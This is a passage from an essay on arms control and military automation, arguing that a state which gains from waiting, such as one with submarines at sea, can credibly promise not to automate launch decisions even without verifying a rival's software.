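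A defender who is losing territory might disagree, particularly if the enemy planned to stop there anyway. The objection also holds for any decision where a state gains a lot by automating alone. Relying on a promise without verification would then be a serious risk, and a government could reasonably refuse to take it.

The pressure to match a rival's speed is much weaker when a country benefits from waiting whatever the rival does. A country with submarines at sea has good reason to wait for confirmation of an attack, even if its rival has lied about its own software. It gives up little by promising to wait, because it would have waited anyway. It would still be safer if both sides showed restraint, since the rival's machines could start a war by mistake. But launching faster wouldn't prevent that mistake, and waiting would leave time to find out whether an attack was deliberate or an accident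 that the other government was trying to stop.
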